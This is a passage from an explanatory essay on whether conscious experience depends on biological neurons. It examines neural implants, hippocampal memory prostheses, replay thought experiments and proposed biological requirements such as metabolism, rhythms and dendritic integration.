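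SL's experience was faint, however. *Lights from the Dark* reports that when researchers showed her striped patterns on her blind side, she sensed that something had appeared but had no experience of its features. Two other patients with similar damage, GY and FS, almost never reported seeing anything in the blind area. Stimulating the motion area on GY's damaged side gave him phosphenes only if researchers also stimulated the matching area in his healthy hemisphere, so an intact hemisphere may contribute to such percepts. SL's case suggests that a person can have a visual sensation without the primary visual cortex on that side. It doesn't show whether the area is part of what realizes the experience of seeing a scene in detail.

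A study of sighted people is also inconclusive. *Characterization of Visual Percepts Evoked by Noninvasive Stimulation* reports that stimulating the parietal cortex still produced phosphenes after researchers had deactivated a site at the back of the head. The paper concludes that this site was probably in visual areas V2 and V3, because the relevant part of the primary visual cortex is too deep in a fold for the pulses to reach easily.

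Stockart and colleagues reviewed 37 articles on recordings from inside the human brain, mostly in people with epilepsy. They find the results broadly consistent with a neural correlate of experience in sensory areas beyond the primary ones, though they don't rule out a contribution from the prefrontal cortex. In one of their own experiments, they trained a computer program to detect from the recordings whether a patient had reported seeing a face. They then showed the patients fainter and clearer faces without asking for a report. The program could still distinguish these using activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, but not using parietal or frontal activity. This makes it less likely that the ventral activity was merely part of giving a report, though it could still be a precursor of the experience.

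Surgeons' electrodes have stimulated some of these later areas, with mixed results. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes a patient who saw a "blue, purple colour" when researchers stimulated a region that responds to colour, and the same site responded most strongly to blue-purple. In another study, stimulating areas that respond to faces caused face-related hallucinations or difficulty naming familiar faces at two thirds of the sites. In a third, stimulating the best-known face area produced either nothing or a simple phosphene. Even where the electrode may have been inside the tissue that realizes the experience, it produced the experience by making the patient's own neurons fire.

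### Beyond the brain

Some philosophers doubt that experience is realized wholly inside the brain. On enactive views, an animal perceives by exploring its surroundings, so its movements and the things it explores help make up the experience. Hurley and Noë give an enactive explanation of seeing through the skin. In *Extended Consciousness*, Wheeler (2015) examines the more general claim that the physical machinery of experience sometimes extends beyond the skull and skin.

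Supporters of this idea begin with memory. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with mild Alzheimer's disease who writes facts in a notebook and consults it as automatically as other people consult their memory. Under their parity principle, a process that would count as part of the mind if it happened inside the head should also count when it happens outside. By this principle, Otto's notebook is part of his memory.

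One could apply the same principle to a blind person's camera and processor, which perform some of the functions of a retina. If the eye and its movements are part of what realizes seeing, an Argus II user who scans a room by turning their head already has an experience with a partly non-biological realizer. Retinal and cochlear implants would then be evidence about what realizes experience as well as what causes it.

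Wheeler does not think the case for extended experience has been made. Otto is not conscious of the information in his notebook until he looks it up, so the example is not direct evidence about what an experience is like. Wheeler considers two further arguments, from sensory substitution and from the theory that experience consists in a relation between the perceiver and the world, and finds neither decisive. He also notes that the parity principle assumes that the same mental process can occur in different materials. Someone who denies this about experience has no reason to accept an argument from implants that relies on the principle.

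Phosphenes are also a problem for the extended view. A researcher can produce one with the camera off while the user sits still, so a simple visual experience does not seem to need exploration. An enactivist could reply that seeing a lone spot of light is very different from ordinary seeing, in which people perceive objects around them. Even if the enactivist is right, the devices have replaced only the parts of the realizer outside the brain, and a supporter of substrate dependence can still hold that the rest must be living neurons.

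### Replaying the brain's activity

We can also apply the test of causes and realizers to the links between neurons. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) does this with a thought experiment based on a 1981 story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In the thought experiment, researchers record every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it, then play the recording back into the same neurons.

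The replay uses a voltage clamp, a real laboratory technique that forces a cell's voltage to follow a chosen course whatever other signals the cell receives. The thought experiment has three steps:

1. The clamp forces every neuron to repeat its recorded spikes. The neurons are still connected, but none of them influences when another fires.
2. Researchers use light to block the synapses, the junctions between neurons, and replay the spikes again.
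3. Surgeons cut out the visual cortex and keep it alive, and researchers replay the spikes in both the removed tissue and the rest of the brain.

The woman presses the button each time because the replay also drives the neurons that control her hand, so her pressing it is no evidence that she sees green. If she does see green in the first step, it is hard to say why blocking the synapses should matter, since they no longer affect which neurons fire. The same reasoning applies to the surgery, and then to further cuts, until her brain is a collection of scattered cells. Gidon and colleagues ask at which step, if any, the experience would stop.

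| Theory | Where the experience would stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | First step | The replay overrides the effects that neurons can have on one another |
| Theories that identify experience with the brain's electromagnetic field | Possibly the third step | Removing tissue changes the shape of the field |
| Recurrent processing, global workspace and higher-order theories | Nowhere, unless they add an assumption | The pattern of activity they require still occurs |
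| Searle's biological naturalism | Unclear | It depends on which causal powers of neurons are needed |

Global workspace theory holds that content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Higher-order theories hold that consciousness requires the brain to represent its own perceptual state.

Functionalists have a better answer than the table suggests. Chalmers's rules for a functional organization require each component to respond to the others, and a clamped neuron does not. The replay reproduces one sequence of states but breaks the rules, so a functionalist of his kind can say that the organization is gone and the experience with it. Gidon and colleagues argue for the opposite view by comparing the brain to a heart. If researchers replayed the activity of every muscle cell in a heart, it would still pump blood, although the cells no longer influenced one another. The theories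 disagree about whether experience, like pumping, depends only on what the parts do.

Gidon and colleagues contrast their case with Zenon Pylyshyn's, in which microchips gradually replace neurons. Pylyshyn's case removes the biology but keeps the causal relations, and the replay does the reverse, at least in its first two steps. Existing implants add spikes to some cells but remove neither the biology nor the causal relations, since those cells are alive and still respond to one another.

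Visual implants might eventually provide a clue, however. Gidon and colleagues argue that if experience depends on neurons influencing one another, then once a device controls enough cortex, adding electrodes would make the experience fade, because the stimulation would stop the neurons from affecting one another. A poor picture from a larger implant would not be enough to show this, since Fine and Boynton's model predicts poor pictures from overlapping receptive fields alone. Researchers would need to find that individual phosphenes dimmed or vanished as the implant controlled more of the surrounding cortex, and to rule out ordinary inhibition between neurons as the cause.

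## Has any device replaced working brain circuitry?

A cochlear or retinal implant links the outside world to the brain, so it has neurons on only one side. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* describes a kind of device with neurons on both sides. The device records spikes in one part of the brain, calculates which spikes a healthy connection would have produced in the next part, and stimulates that part to match. Researchers have developed this approach furthest in the hippocampus. In smaller experiments, researchers have also connected electronic neurons to a lobster's nervous system and a chip to a rat's brain.

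### The route from CA3 to CA1

Signals reach the hippocampus mainly from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area that gathers input from much of the rest of the cortex. They pass through three regions in turn, the dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1, and CA1 sends signals back towards the cortex. CA1 also receives some input directly from the entorhinal cortex.

The hippocampus helps form lasting memories, and the synapses between CA3 and CA1 change as an animal learns. When one cell repeatedly signals another, the link between them grows stronger. PBS's *Inside the Memory Machine* explains that CA1's firing depends on the right signal from CA3. Researchers use the word "code" for the pattern of firing that goes with remembering a particular item. If the code is weak when a rat should be storing something, the rat is likely to make a mistake a few seconds later.

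### Predicting CA1's spikes

Theodore Berger, Dong Song and colleagues at the University of Southern California developed a model of this connection, and a group at Wake Forest in North Carolina tested it in animals and patients. The multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model predicts the spikes of several CA1 cells from those of several CA3 cells.

The researchers first record both groups of cells during a memory task, then fit one equation to each CA1 cell. They divide time into short steps and write *xᵢ(t)* = 1 if CA3 cell *i* fires in step *t*, and 0 if it does not. The CA1 cell's own spikes, *y(t)*, work the same way. In simplified form, the model is

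*w(t) = Σ kᵢ(τ) xᵢ(t − τ) + Σ h(τ) y(t − τ) + n(t)*

*y(t) = 1 if w(t) ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise*

Here *w* corresponds to the CA1 cell's voltage before it fires. The first sum runs over all the recorded CA3 cells and over past steps, and *kᵢ(τ)* is the effect of a spike that cell *i* fired *τ* steps ago. The second sum adds the after-effects of the CA1 cell's own spikes, *n* is random noise, and *θ* is the threshold for firing. The full model is nonlinear, so it can also account for two spikes close together having more or less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

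Suppose there are two CA3 cells, A and B, and the threshold is 1. A spike from A adds 0.6 one step later and 0.3 two steps later, while a spike from B adds 0.5 and then 0.2. After the CA1 cell fires, its own spike subtracts 0.8 in the next step. Leaving out the noise, the model gives:

| Step | CA3 cells that fire | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of own spike | Total | CA1 cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
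| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Silent |
| 2 | A and B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Silent |
| 3 | A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.4 | Fires |
| 4 | None | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.3 | Silent |

Without the effect of its own spike, the CA1 cell would have reached 1.1 in step 4 and fired again. The device would send a pulse to the CA1 electrode in step 3.

The stimulation only roughly reproduces the predicted firing. In the human trials, no electrode delivered more than 20 pulses per second, so it could not match a cell that the model predicted would fire faster. Each pulse can also fire many cells near the electrode's tip, whereas the equation describes only one cell.

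Cutsuridis (2019), in *Memory Prosthesis*, points out that the researchers fitted the early model to a single task in well-trained animals and that it could not learn. A healthy connection between CA3 and CA1 changes with experience, so a fixed model leaves out part of what the connection does. Berger's group later added a rule that adjusts connection strength according to spike timing, but Cutsuridis considers it far too simple to capture the chemistry of real synapses.

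### Rats and monkeys

*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* describes the task the rats learned. A rat presses a single lever, then pokes its nose into an opening on the opposite wall during a delay of 1 to 30 seconds. Two levers then appear, and the rat has to press the one it did not press before. Its accuracy falls steadily as the delay gets longer.

Berger, Hampson and colleagues (2011), in *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory*, stimulated the hippocampus in patterns derived from the model while the rats were storing the position of the first lever. The stimulation improved the performance of rats with a normal hippocampus. The researchers then used a drug to block transmission at synapses, which disrupted the firing of hippocampal cells and impaired the rats' memory. Stimulation in the model's patterns restored their performance.

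In the normal rats, the device strengthened a signal their own neurons were already producing. In the drugged rats, it made up for a blocked connection, which is the closest the hippocampal work has come to replacing one. But the drug left the cells on both sides in place, and the stimulated neurons still had to pass the signal on. The rats also had to remember only one of two positions, so the device could restore their performance without reproducing much of what CA3 normally conveys.

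The researchers also used patterns from one rat to improve the memory of another, though the group later described this transfer as limited. If patterns from another animal can help at all, the device does not need to copy an individual's own firing exactly.

The group next tested the method in monkeys, which had to pick out an item they had seen before a delay. Stimulating CA1 reduced their errors, and their performance kept improving as the stimulation continued over many sessions. The monkeys still had their own CA3 and CA1, so the device was again strengthening a signal. The gradual gain suggests that repeated stimulation changed the living circuit, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came directly from the device.

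### Trials in people with epilepsy

Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, reported the first human test. The eight participants already had electrodes in their brains to locate where their seizures began. They looked at a simple image, such as a block of colour, and after a short delay picked it out from four or five images. The researchers built a model for each patient from that patient's correct trials, then stimulated CA1 in the model's pattern while the patient repeated the task.

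Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that patients' scores on a memory test rose 37% over baseline. Scores rose 35% in a second test, in which patients had to recognize distinctive photographs up to 75 minutes after first seeing them. These are proportional increases, so a 37% gain would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Hampson described the system's stimulation "not as a replacement for innate memory function, but as a boost to it".

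*Improvement in Delayed Recognition Using a Novel Neural Prosthesis* (Wicks, Witcher and colleagues), an early report on three patients, compared the model's pattern with random pulses and with no stimulation. Recognition 30 to 50 minutes later was significantly better with the model's pattern than with either. The comparison with random pulses matters because the model's pulses are slow, and slow pulses might help memory whatever their pattern. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* that ordinary high-frequency stimulation of the hippocampus often impairs memory.

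*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) covers 25 people with epilepsy, some of whom had also had head injuries. One method used the MIMO model to predict CA1's firing from CA3's, as before. The other used a "memory decoding model" to find the pattern of firing that went with a category of image, such as animals or tools, and the stimulator delivered that pattern whenever an image from the category appeared. Nine patients received only the first kind of stimulation, eleven only the second, and four both.

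On about a third of trials, the patients received no stimulation. On another third, they received a control pattern, either random or from the wrong category. At least 15 minutes after the session, they rated how familiar various images looked. An answer counted as correct if the patient rated the original image as familiar, rated it at least as familiar as one that had appeared beside it, and was not certain of having seen a completely new image. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

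| Patients | No stimulation | Model's pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired memory, both methods (12) | 61.9 | 75.5 | 56.4 |
| Normal memory, both methods (12) | 76.1 | 83.0 | 75.9 |
| Impaired memory, MIMO only (5) | 54.9 | 73.1 | 40.3 |
| Normal memory, MIMO only (6) | 77.1 | 88.2 | 73.3 |

The model's pattern did better than no stimulation in every row, so its advantage is not only because random pulses did harm. But the researchers left out images of buildings because category stimulation had always reduced performance on them, which makes the category method's results look better than they were. They also sorted the patients by injury and memory after the experiment, which left some groups with only one or two people. In two patients with normal memory and a history of mild head impacts, patterns for the wrong category helped as much as the right ones, so Roeder and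 colleagues acknowledge that any slow stimulation might help such people.

Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested the category method more closely in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, with less encouraging results. Of their 14 patients, 12 also appear in the 2022 analysis. Each patient had a fixed four-second pattern for each of five categories. Memory improved significantly in nine of the 67 combinations of patient and category and worsened in five. With all categories combined, three patients improved and four got worse.

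Almost all the category gains came from the six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, five of whom improved in at least one category. But patterns for the wrong category also improved memory in seven combinations and worsened it in nine, so the patterns were less specific than the researchers had intended. Each patient had only about seven trials per category with the matching pattern, so the study had roughly a 10% chance of detecting a real effect of the size the researchers assumed. With so little statistical power, some of the significant changes may be due to chance.

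The pattern for "animal" was the same for every animal, but the patient had to recognize a particular picture, so the patient's own neurons must have supplied whatever distinguished a penguin from a horse. The MIMO model comes closer to replacing a connection because it calculates its output from current CA3 activity, but its information still comes from living CA3 cells.

In every human trial, the researchers stimulated the hippocampus while the patient was storing an image, and the patient later had to recognize it without stimulation. In the 2022 and 2024 studies, the stimulation began when the image appeared and lasted four seconds. Patients in the 2024 study touched the image after about 1.9 seconds on average, which removed it from the screen, so the pulses often continued after it had gone. CA3 and CA1 kept working alongside the device, so it strengthened signals in a living circuit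 rather than replacing the circuit.

A device can improve memory without imitating the circuit. Cutsuridis describes a study by Ezzyat's group in which a computer learned to recognize from 25 patients' brain activity when they were storing words poorly. Stimulation at those moments improved recall, although the system did not model the connections between hippocampal cells. Better memory scores alone therefore cannot show that a device is performing a circuit's function.

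Most of the evidence for the MIMO method also comes from the same two collaborating groups. Mo and colleagues count eight patients and say researchers have yet to establish how general the effect is. The 2022 paper lists 13 patients who received MIMO stimulation, but they came from the same pool as those in the first trial.

### Electronic neurons in a lobster

The clearest case of an electronic device working as part of a neural circuit comes from a lobster. A cluster of about 30 nerve cells, the stomatogastric ganglion, controls the lobster's stomach muscles. Fourteen of these cells form the pyloric circuit, which produces rhythmic bursts and can keep doing so after researchers remove the ganglion from the body.

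Around 2000, Attila Szücs, Allen Selverston and colleagues in San Diego built an electronic circuit whose voltage rose and fell like that of a pyloric neuron. They connected it to living neurons in both directions with an artificial synapse, which measured the two voltages and injected a current that depended on the difference between them:

*I = g(Vₑ − Vₙ)*

Here *Vₑ* is the electronic neuron's voltage, *Vₙ* is the living neuron's, and *g* is the strength of the connection. The current pulls the living cell's voltage towards the electronic neuron's if *g* is positive and pushes the two apart if *g* is negative. The rhythm of the combined circuit depended on both the size and the sign of *g*.

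The researchers impaired the rhythm of living neurons, then restored it by adding the electronic neuron. The device did the work of one neuron, or at most a few, for the length of a laboratory recording. Unlike the hippocampal prosthesis, it exchanged continuous signals with its neighbours, and they influenced each other. The rest of the circuit consisted of living cells, including those that send the rhythm to the muscles.

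### A cerebellar chip in rats

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps coordinate movement and learns to time some reflexes. If a tone regularly comes just before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink at the tone. Matti Mintz of Tel Aviv University and his collaborators built a chip that imitates how the cerebellum learns this.

The chip received signals recorded from the brainstem structures that normally relay information about the tone and the puff to the cerebellum. It adjusted its connections as the two occurred together and sent its output to brain cells on the route to the eyelid. In a demonstration reported in 2011, researchers disabled an anaesthetized rat's cerebellum, so the rat could no longer learn the reflex. With the chip connected, the rat learned to blink at the tone. A version published in 2015 reproduced this kind of learning with a purpose-built chip,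 again in anaesthetized rats.

This chip replaced a function more completely than the hippocampal devices did, and it could learn. It performed one task of a brain region that contains a very large number of neurons, without reproducing them cell by cell. It replaced that function only during the experiment, and the neurons on both sides of it were alive. Because the rats were anaesthetized, their blinking is not evidence about whether an experience survived the replacement.

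### Artificial neurons that have not replaced any cells

Some engineers have tried to make a single artificial neuron as accurate as possible. In 2019, Alain Nogaret's group at the University of Bath reported silicon circuits that modelled the ion channels of rat neurons, including cells from the hippocampus. When given the same varying currents, the circuits and the living cells responded almost identically. The circuits reproduced how a cell's voltage responds to current, but not its chemical signalling or its changing connections.

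In 2025, Jun Yao's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reported another type of artificial neuron, built with tiny protein wires made by bacteria. It worked at about a tenth of a volt, close to the size of a natural spike, while many earlier artificial neurons needed much higher voltages. The group connected one to living cells and used it to process their signals in real time. Neither project replaced a cell in a working brain with an artificial neuron.

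An implant that took over a hippocampal connection would also need to learn. Mo and colleagues propose building its synapses from memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. They calculate that such an implant would have to record from and stimulate through at least 16 channels at once and survive more than a billion changes to each synapse.

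### How much the hippocampus can tell us

The two cases closest to replacement involved unconscious rats and a ganglion removed from its animal. In the awake animals and patients, living neurons remained on both sides of the device, and its signals could reach the rest of the brain only through them. If a patient had an experience of remembering, those neurons could have produced all of it.

Even replacing the whole hippocampus might reveal little about experience, because people can lose much of it and remain conscious. The best-known example is Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides in 1953 to control his epilepsy. He could still see, hear and hold a conversation, but he remembered almost nothing that happened to him afterwards. This suggests that most of the hippocampus is not part of the physical basis of ordinary sight or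 hearing. Similarly, the cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious.

Replacing tissue that probably lies outside the realizer would be only weak evidence for substrate independence, as with the sensory implants. But the hippocampus may be more likely to be part of the realizer for some experiences than for others. For example, it could contribute to the experience of reliving a past event even if it contributes nothing to seeing a spot of light.

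There is also some evidence that the hippocampus matters for sight. The 2026 mouse study *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* argues that mice need it, at least in the short term, for a form of vision that may be conscious. Molaison's case does not rule this out in people, because psychologists tested him after his brain had time to adjust. If the healthy human hippocampus contributes to sight, replacing it with an electronic circuit would be a much stronger test than his case suggests.

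## Which features of neurons are said to matter, and has any device removed them?

Defenders of substrate dependence disagree about which physical features experience needs. Some point to the way a cell keeps itself alive, and others to the electrical rhythms of the whole brain, the chemical signals between cells, or the processing inside a single cell. Some of these proposals have support from anaesthetics, which remove experience while leaving the brain alive. For each feature, we can ask whether an implant has ever removed it from tissue that realizes an experience.

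### Metabolism and self-maintenance

Metabolism is the chemistry by which a cell gets energy and rebuilds its own parts. Biologists use the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, for systems that continually regenerate their own material and maintain a boundary with their surroundings. Seth contrasts living cells with a car factory, which makes cars but does not make itself.

Seth links self-maintenance to experience through perception. On the theory he favours, what we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, and the brain corrects this guess as new signals arrive. The brain also makes guesses about the state of the body, mainly to keep the body alive, and Seth thinks this purpose explains why emotions and moods feel good or bad. Every neuron also has to keep itself alive, so Seth sees a continuous activity that runs from the chemistry of single cells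 up to conscious perception.

The last step is the weakest, because a system can help keep a body alive without rebuilding its own parts, as a pacemaker does. Seth tries to support this step with the free energy principle, a mathematical theory that living things persist by staying in the states they expect to be in. In his view, metabolism and perception both minimize the same kind of quantity. He acknowledges that scientists still dispute the principle's larger claims, and that his case "is not watertight".

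People faint within about ten seconds when blood stops reaching the brain, so human experience clearly needs metabolism. But neurons without a blood supply also stop signalling normally, and that loss of signalling might end experience. As more specific evidence that metabolism and signalling are hard to separate, Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which found that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If so, a neuron's firing depends partly on its own chemical condition, and a replacement that responded only to signals from other cells would fire differently.

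Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, maintain a strong voltage across their inner membranes. The biochemist Nick Lane suggests that the resulting electromagnetic fields influence synapses and spikes, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the mitochondrial processes that generate these fields. Mice with certain mitochondrial defects do need much less of some anaesthetic gases, but this is not good evidence for the fields, because a poor energy supply would also weaken ordinary signalling between neurons.

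No sensory implant removes metabolism from the cortex. Implants rely on it, because the spikes they trigger run on the cell's own energy.

### Electrical rhythms and fields

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith also ties experience to metabolism, but he thinks that considering life in general explains only part of it. His main conjecture is that felt experience depends on the combination of two kinds of activity in nervous systems. Neurons send signals to particular other neurons through synapses, and large groups of neurons also rise and fall in voltage together, mostly without reaching the threshold for a spike. Electrodes on the scalp pick up these large-scale rhythms as brain waves.

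He supports this by describing what experience is like. At any moment, a person attends to one thing while other sights and sounds remain in the background, and bodily feelings, mood and energy affect the whole experience. A rhythm spanning much of the brain would have a similar character, because every sense and the state of the body could affect it at once.

His other evidence comes from fruit flies. When researchers moved a shape through a fly's field of view, its brain produced a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second. Reward changed the strength of this response, which was much weaker when the fly was in a sleep-like state. A slower wave in the same brains showed neither effect. In a 2020 experiment, flies saw a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates, and their brain activity normally followed the larger object's flicker. The researchers then associated the smaller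 object with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit in the fly's brain. The flies became more likely to attend to the smaller object, and the fast rhythm locked on to its flicker.

These experiments connect the rhythm with attention, but a fly might attend to something without experiencing it. They also don't show whether the rhythm itself affects anything or only accompanies the spikes that do. Anaesthetics leave the same doubt because they greatly change the rhythms of the human brain but also change the activity of synapses and the pattern of spikes. Block raised another objection, asking Godfrey-Smith why the constant flicker of modern electric lights, which might be expected to disturb the brain's rhythms, has no obvious effect on experience. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question and did not answer it.

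Electromagnetic field theories hold that the physical basis of experience is the field that the brain's electrical activity produces. Experiments on slices of animal brain show that fields of natural strength can slightly shift the timing of spikes. A study published in 1951 suggests that vision can tolerate a lot of interference with the field. Karl Lashley and his colleagues reported laying strips of gold foil on one monkey's visual cortex and pushing gold pins into another's, to short-circuit any currents that pattern vision might depend on. The monkeys could still recognize the patterns they had learned. However, the experiment tested an older theory about steady currents, and it measured only behaviour.

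A cortical implant puts metal into the brain and adds strong, brief currents around each electrode, yet the person still sees or feels something. This suggests that a simple percept can survive a local disturbance of the brain's electric field. It doesn't show that a person could have the percept without the brain's rhythms, which continue elsewhere.

### Alternating electrical and chemical signals

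Neurons carry signals electrically along their fibres but usually pass them to other neurons chemically. Block suggests that this alternation might be necessary for consciousness. In his interview with Carroll, he called the idea "just a speculation".

Block supports his proposal with an argument from evolution. Comb jellies are soft-bodied sea animals that, at least at one stage of life, have an almost entirely electrical nervous system, with chemical synapses only where it meets the sense cells and the cells that produce movement. As Chandaria and colleagues summarize the argument, electrical nervous systems of this kind have not led to animals that are strong candidates for consciousness, but electrochemical ones have. They add that electrochemical signalling may matter because it supports large-scale patterns of activity, which would bring Block's proposal closer to Godfrey-Smith's.

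The evolutionary evidence rests on a single branch of the animal family tree, and Block told Carroll that biologists' view of its early history is "in a state of flux". Godfrey-Smith offers another explanation for the success of electrochemical animals, which is that experience can change the strength of their chemical synapses. A purely electrical network would be fast, but learning might be difficult in it. Chemical synapses might therefore have led to complex animals whether or not they contribute anything further to experience. Godfrey-Smith also objects that Block has not explained why switching between electrical and chemical signals should produce a feeling.

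Block says that he is not a "substrate dependence person", but by "substrate" he means only the material, such as the particular ions that neurons use. If the term also covers the mechanism, his view is a form of substrate dependence. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post by SelfAwarePatterns (2025), describes his reply to the objection that the mechanism beneath a computation is just a finer-grained computation. Block says that anyone who keeps looking at lower levels will eventually reach something that is not computational.

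Anaesthetics show that chemical synapses matter in human brains. Propofol strengthens the effect of a transmitter that inhibits neurons, and ketamine blocks one type of receptor for a transmitter that excites them. But these drugs also disrupt the flow of information through the brain, so a functionalist would also expect them to affect experience.

Some devices have removed the need for a chemical step. With a cochlear implant, hair cells no longer need to release transmitter to the auditory nerve, though this step comes before the experience. The hippocampal device acted inside the brain, where its pulses replaced a chemical connection that a drug had blocked in rats.

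### Computation inside dendrites

Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. In the large pyramidal cells of the cortex, one long dendrite runs up towards the brain's surface and ends in a tuft. Sensory signals arrive mostly near the cell body, while feedback from later areas arrives mostly at the tuft. If both arrive close together, the upper dendrite produces a long-lasting electrical event carried by calcium, and the cell fires a burst of spikes. A single cell can therefore detect when sensory input matches feedback.

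Jaan Aru, Matthew Larkum and their collaborators argue that this coupling makes information conscious. On their account, the thalamus helps control whether the upper dendrite can influence the cell body. A person would be conscious only while this influence is possible, and would be conscious of whatever the coupled cells represent.

This proposal has the most direct evidence from anaesthetics. In 2020, Mototaka Suzuki and Larkum reported using light to excite the upper dendrites of pyramidal cells in mice. In awake mice, the cell bodies fired strongly in response. Three different anaesthetics blocked this response, and so did silencing part of the thalamus. In an earlier experiment, Larkum's group found that raising or lowering activity in these dendrites changed how small a whisker movement a mouse could detect.

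The evidence comes from mice, and detecting a movement is not the same as experiencing it, but the mechanism does disappear when consciousness presumably does. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that experiments have linked dendritic integration to consciousness, but point out that nobody has shown that only biological cells can perform this integration. An electronic circuit can also respond strongly when two inputs coincide.

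Current from a cortical implant can make a cell fire whether or not its two kinds of input coincide, so the first spikes can bypass the computation that Aru and Larkum consider essential. This does not refute their theory, because the spikes spread to other living cells, whose dendrites work normally, and feedback can still reach the stimulated cells. To remove dendritic integration, a device would have to block it throughout the tissue that realizes the experience.

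### Chemicals that spread widely

Small groups of neurons in the brainstem and at the base of the forebrain send fibres to much of the brain. They release acetylcholine, noradrenaline, serotonin and dopamine, which alter the responses of many other cells. Nitric oxide spreads even more freely because it passes through cell membranes. Seth reports the philosopher Rosa Cao's argument that a silicon copy of the brain would need to detect nitric oxide, or a simulation of it, at an impractically large number of places.

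Cao's argument is about how hard it would be to copy what neurons do, and it doesn't show that nitric oxide makes anything conscious. The evidence about experience is clearer for the other chemicals. During REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid, the cells that release noradrenaline and serotonin almost stop firing, while acetylcholine levels are high. Vivid experience therefore doesn't need the waking mixture of these chemicals. Acetylcholine is a better candidate for a chemical that experience needs. Suzuki and Larkum found that blocking its receptors in the cortex had the same effect on the upper dendrites as an anaesthetic. Here chemical modulation seems to matter because it allows a particular kind of processing.

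Sensory implants do not remove these chemicals from the cortex. A user who falls asleep or becomes more alert still undergoes the usual chemical changes.

### What implants leave alone and what they disturb

An implant in the sensory cortex leaves the features above mostly untouched, but its current disturbs the input cells receive through their synapses and the timing of their spikes. The table also lists the devices that have come closest to removing each feature from a working circuit.

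| Feature | Effect of implants in the sensory cortex | Closest case of removal | Removed from tissue that realizes an experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism and self-maintenance | None; implants depend on it | Electronic neuron in a lobster's stomach circuit | No |
| Large-scale rhythms and fields | Artificial activity in a small area | Cerebellar chip in anaesthetized rats | No |
| Alternating electrical and chemical signals | Current fires some cells without the usual chemical input | Hippocampal device in rats with blocked synapses | No |
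| Computation in dendrites | Current fires some cells without it | Electronic neuron in a lobster's stomach circuit | No |
| Diffuse chemical modulation | Little or none | Electronic neuron in a lobster's stomach circuit | No |
| Natural synaptic input | Current overrides it in some cells | Cortical implants | Possibly, in some cells |
| Natural spike timing | Pulses replace it in some cells | Cortical implants | Possibly, in some cells |

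The word "possibly" reflects the dispute about whether the primary sensory areas belong to the realizer. If they do, the percepts of implant users count against any theory that requires every cell there to fire exactly as it naturally would. These percepts are less of a problem for Godfrey-Smith, who thinks that small differences in timing make small differences to experience. People in the touch experiments did find some patterns of pulses more natural than others.

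The cases of removal in the table are weak evidence about experience. The lobster's circuit was outside the animal, the rats with the cerebellar chip were unconscious, and the hippocampus may lie outside the tissue that realizes most experiences.

### Needed in brains or needed in general

A functionalist can accept all the evidence from anaesthetics and still deny that experience depends on biology. Klatzmann and Doerig compare experience to addition. The brain uses ion channels, transmitters and a supply of energy to add two numbers, and it fails if any of these stops working, but a calculator adds without them. A feature can therefore be necessary for a function in brains but not in general. Similarly, every conscious creature we know of lives on Earth, but that is no reason to think consciousness is impossible elsewhere.

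Anyone who claims that consciousness depends on biology has to show both that a biological feature matters to consciousness and that nothing non-biological can supply it. The case that dendritic integration matters is fairly strong, but the case that only biology can supply it is weak. Metabolism is harder to reproduce, because machines do not rebuild themselves as cells do, but nobody has shown that this difference affects experience. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* similarly argues that a simulation of the body's self-regulation differs physically from the real process but might still perform a similar function, so the physical difference alone does not settle whether consciousness needs the real process.

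Klatzmann and Doerig also consider the fact that voltages in the brain change continuously. A digital computer must round numbers, and in a chaotic system even a tiny rounding error soon changes the result. Weather is chaotic too, yet a computer model can capture how hurricanes form, how large they grow and how fast they move, even if it cannot predict the exact weather on a distant day. The brain's continuous changes matter only if experience depends on details that a computer model of the brain would lose.

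Functionalists face a difficulty too. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) develops it by simulating a brain of five neurons, building on the replay thought experiment by Gidon, Aru and Larkum. A green light makes all five neurons fire, while a red or blue light makes only one fire. The researchers recorded the response to green, then used a simulated voltage clamp to hold every neuron to the recording. When they showed the green light again, the neurons followed the recording by themselves, so the clamp injected no current. But it would have prevented any other response. Since a computation includes what a system would do with other inputs, the clamp had changed the computation without changing the activity.

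If experience depends on computation, the idle clamp could change or remove an experience without changing any neuron's activity. The researchers take this paradox as a reason to doubt computational functionalism. A functionalist can reply, as with the original thought experiment, that the clamp changes the neurons' causal relations. But because this clamp is idle, the reply implies that experience depends partly on things that never happen.

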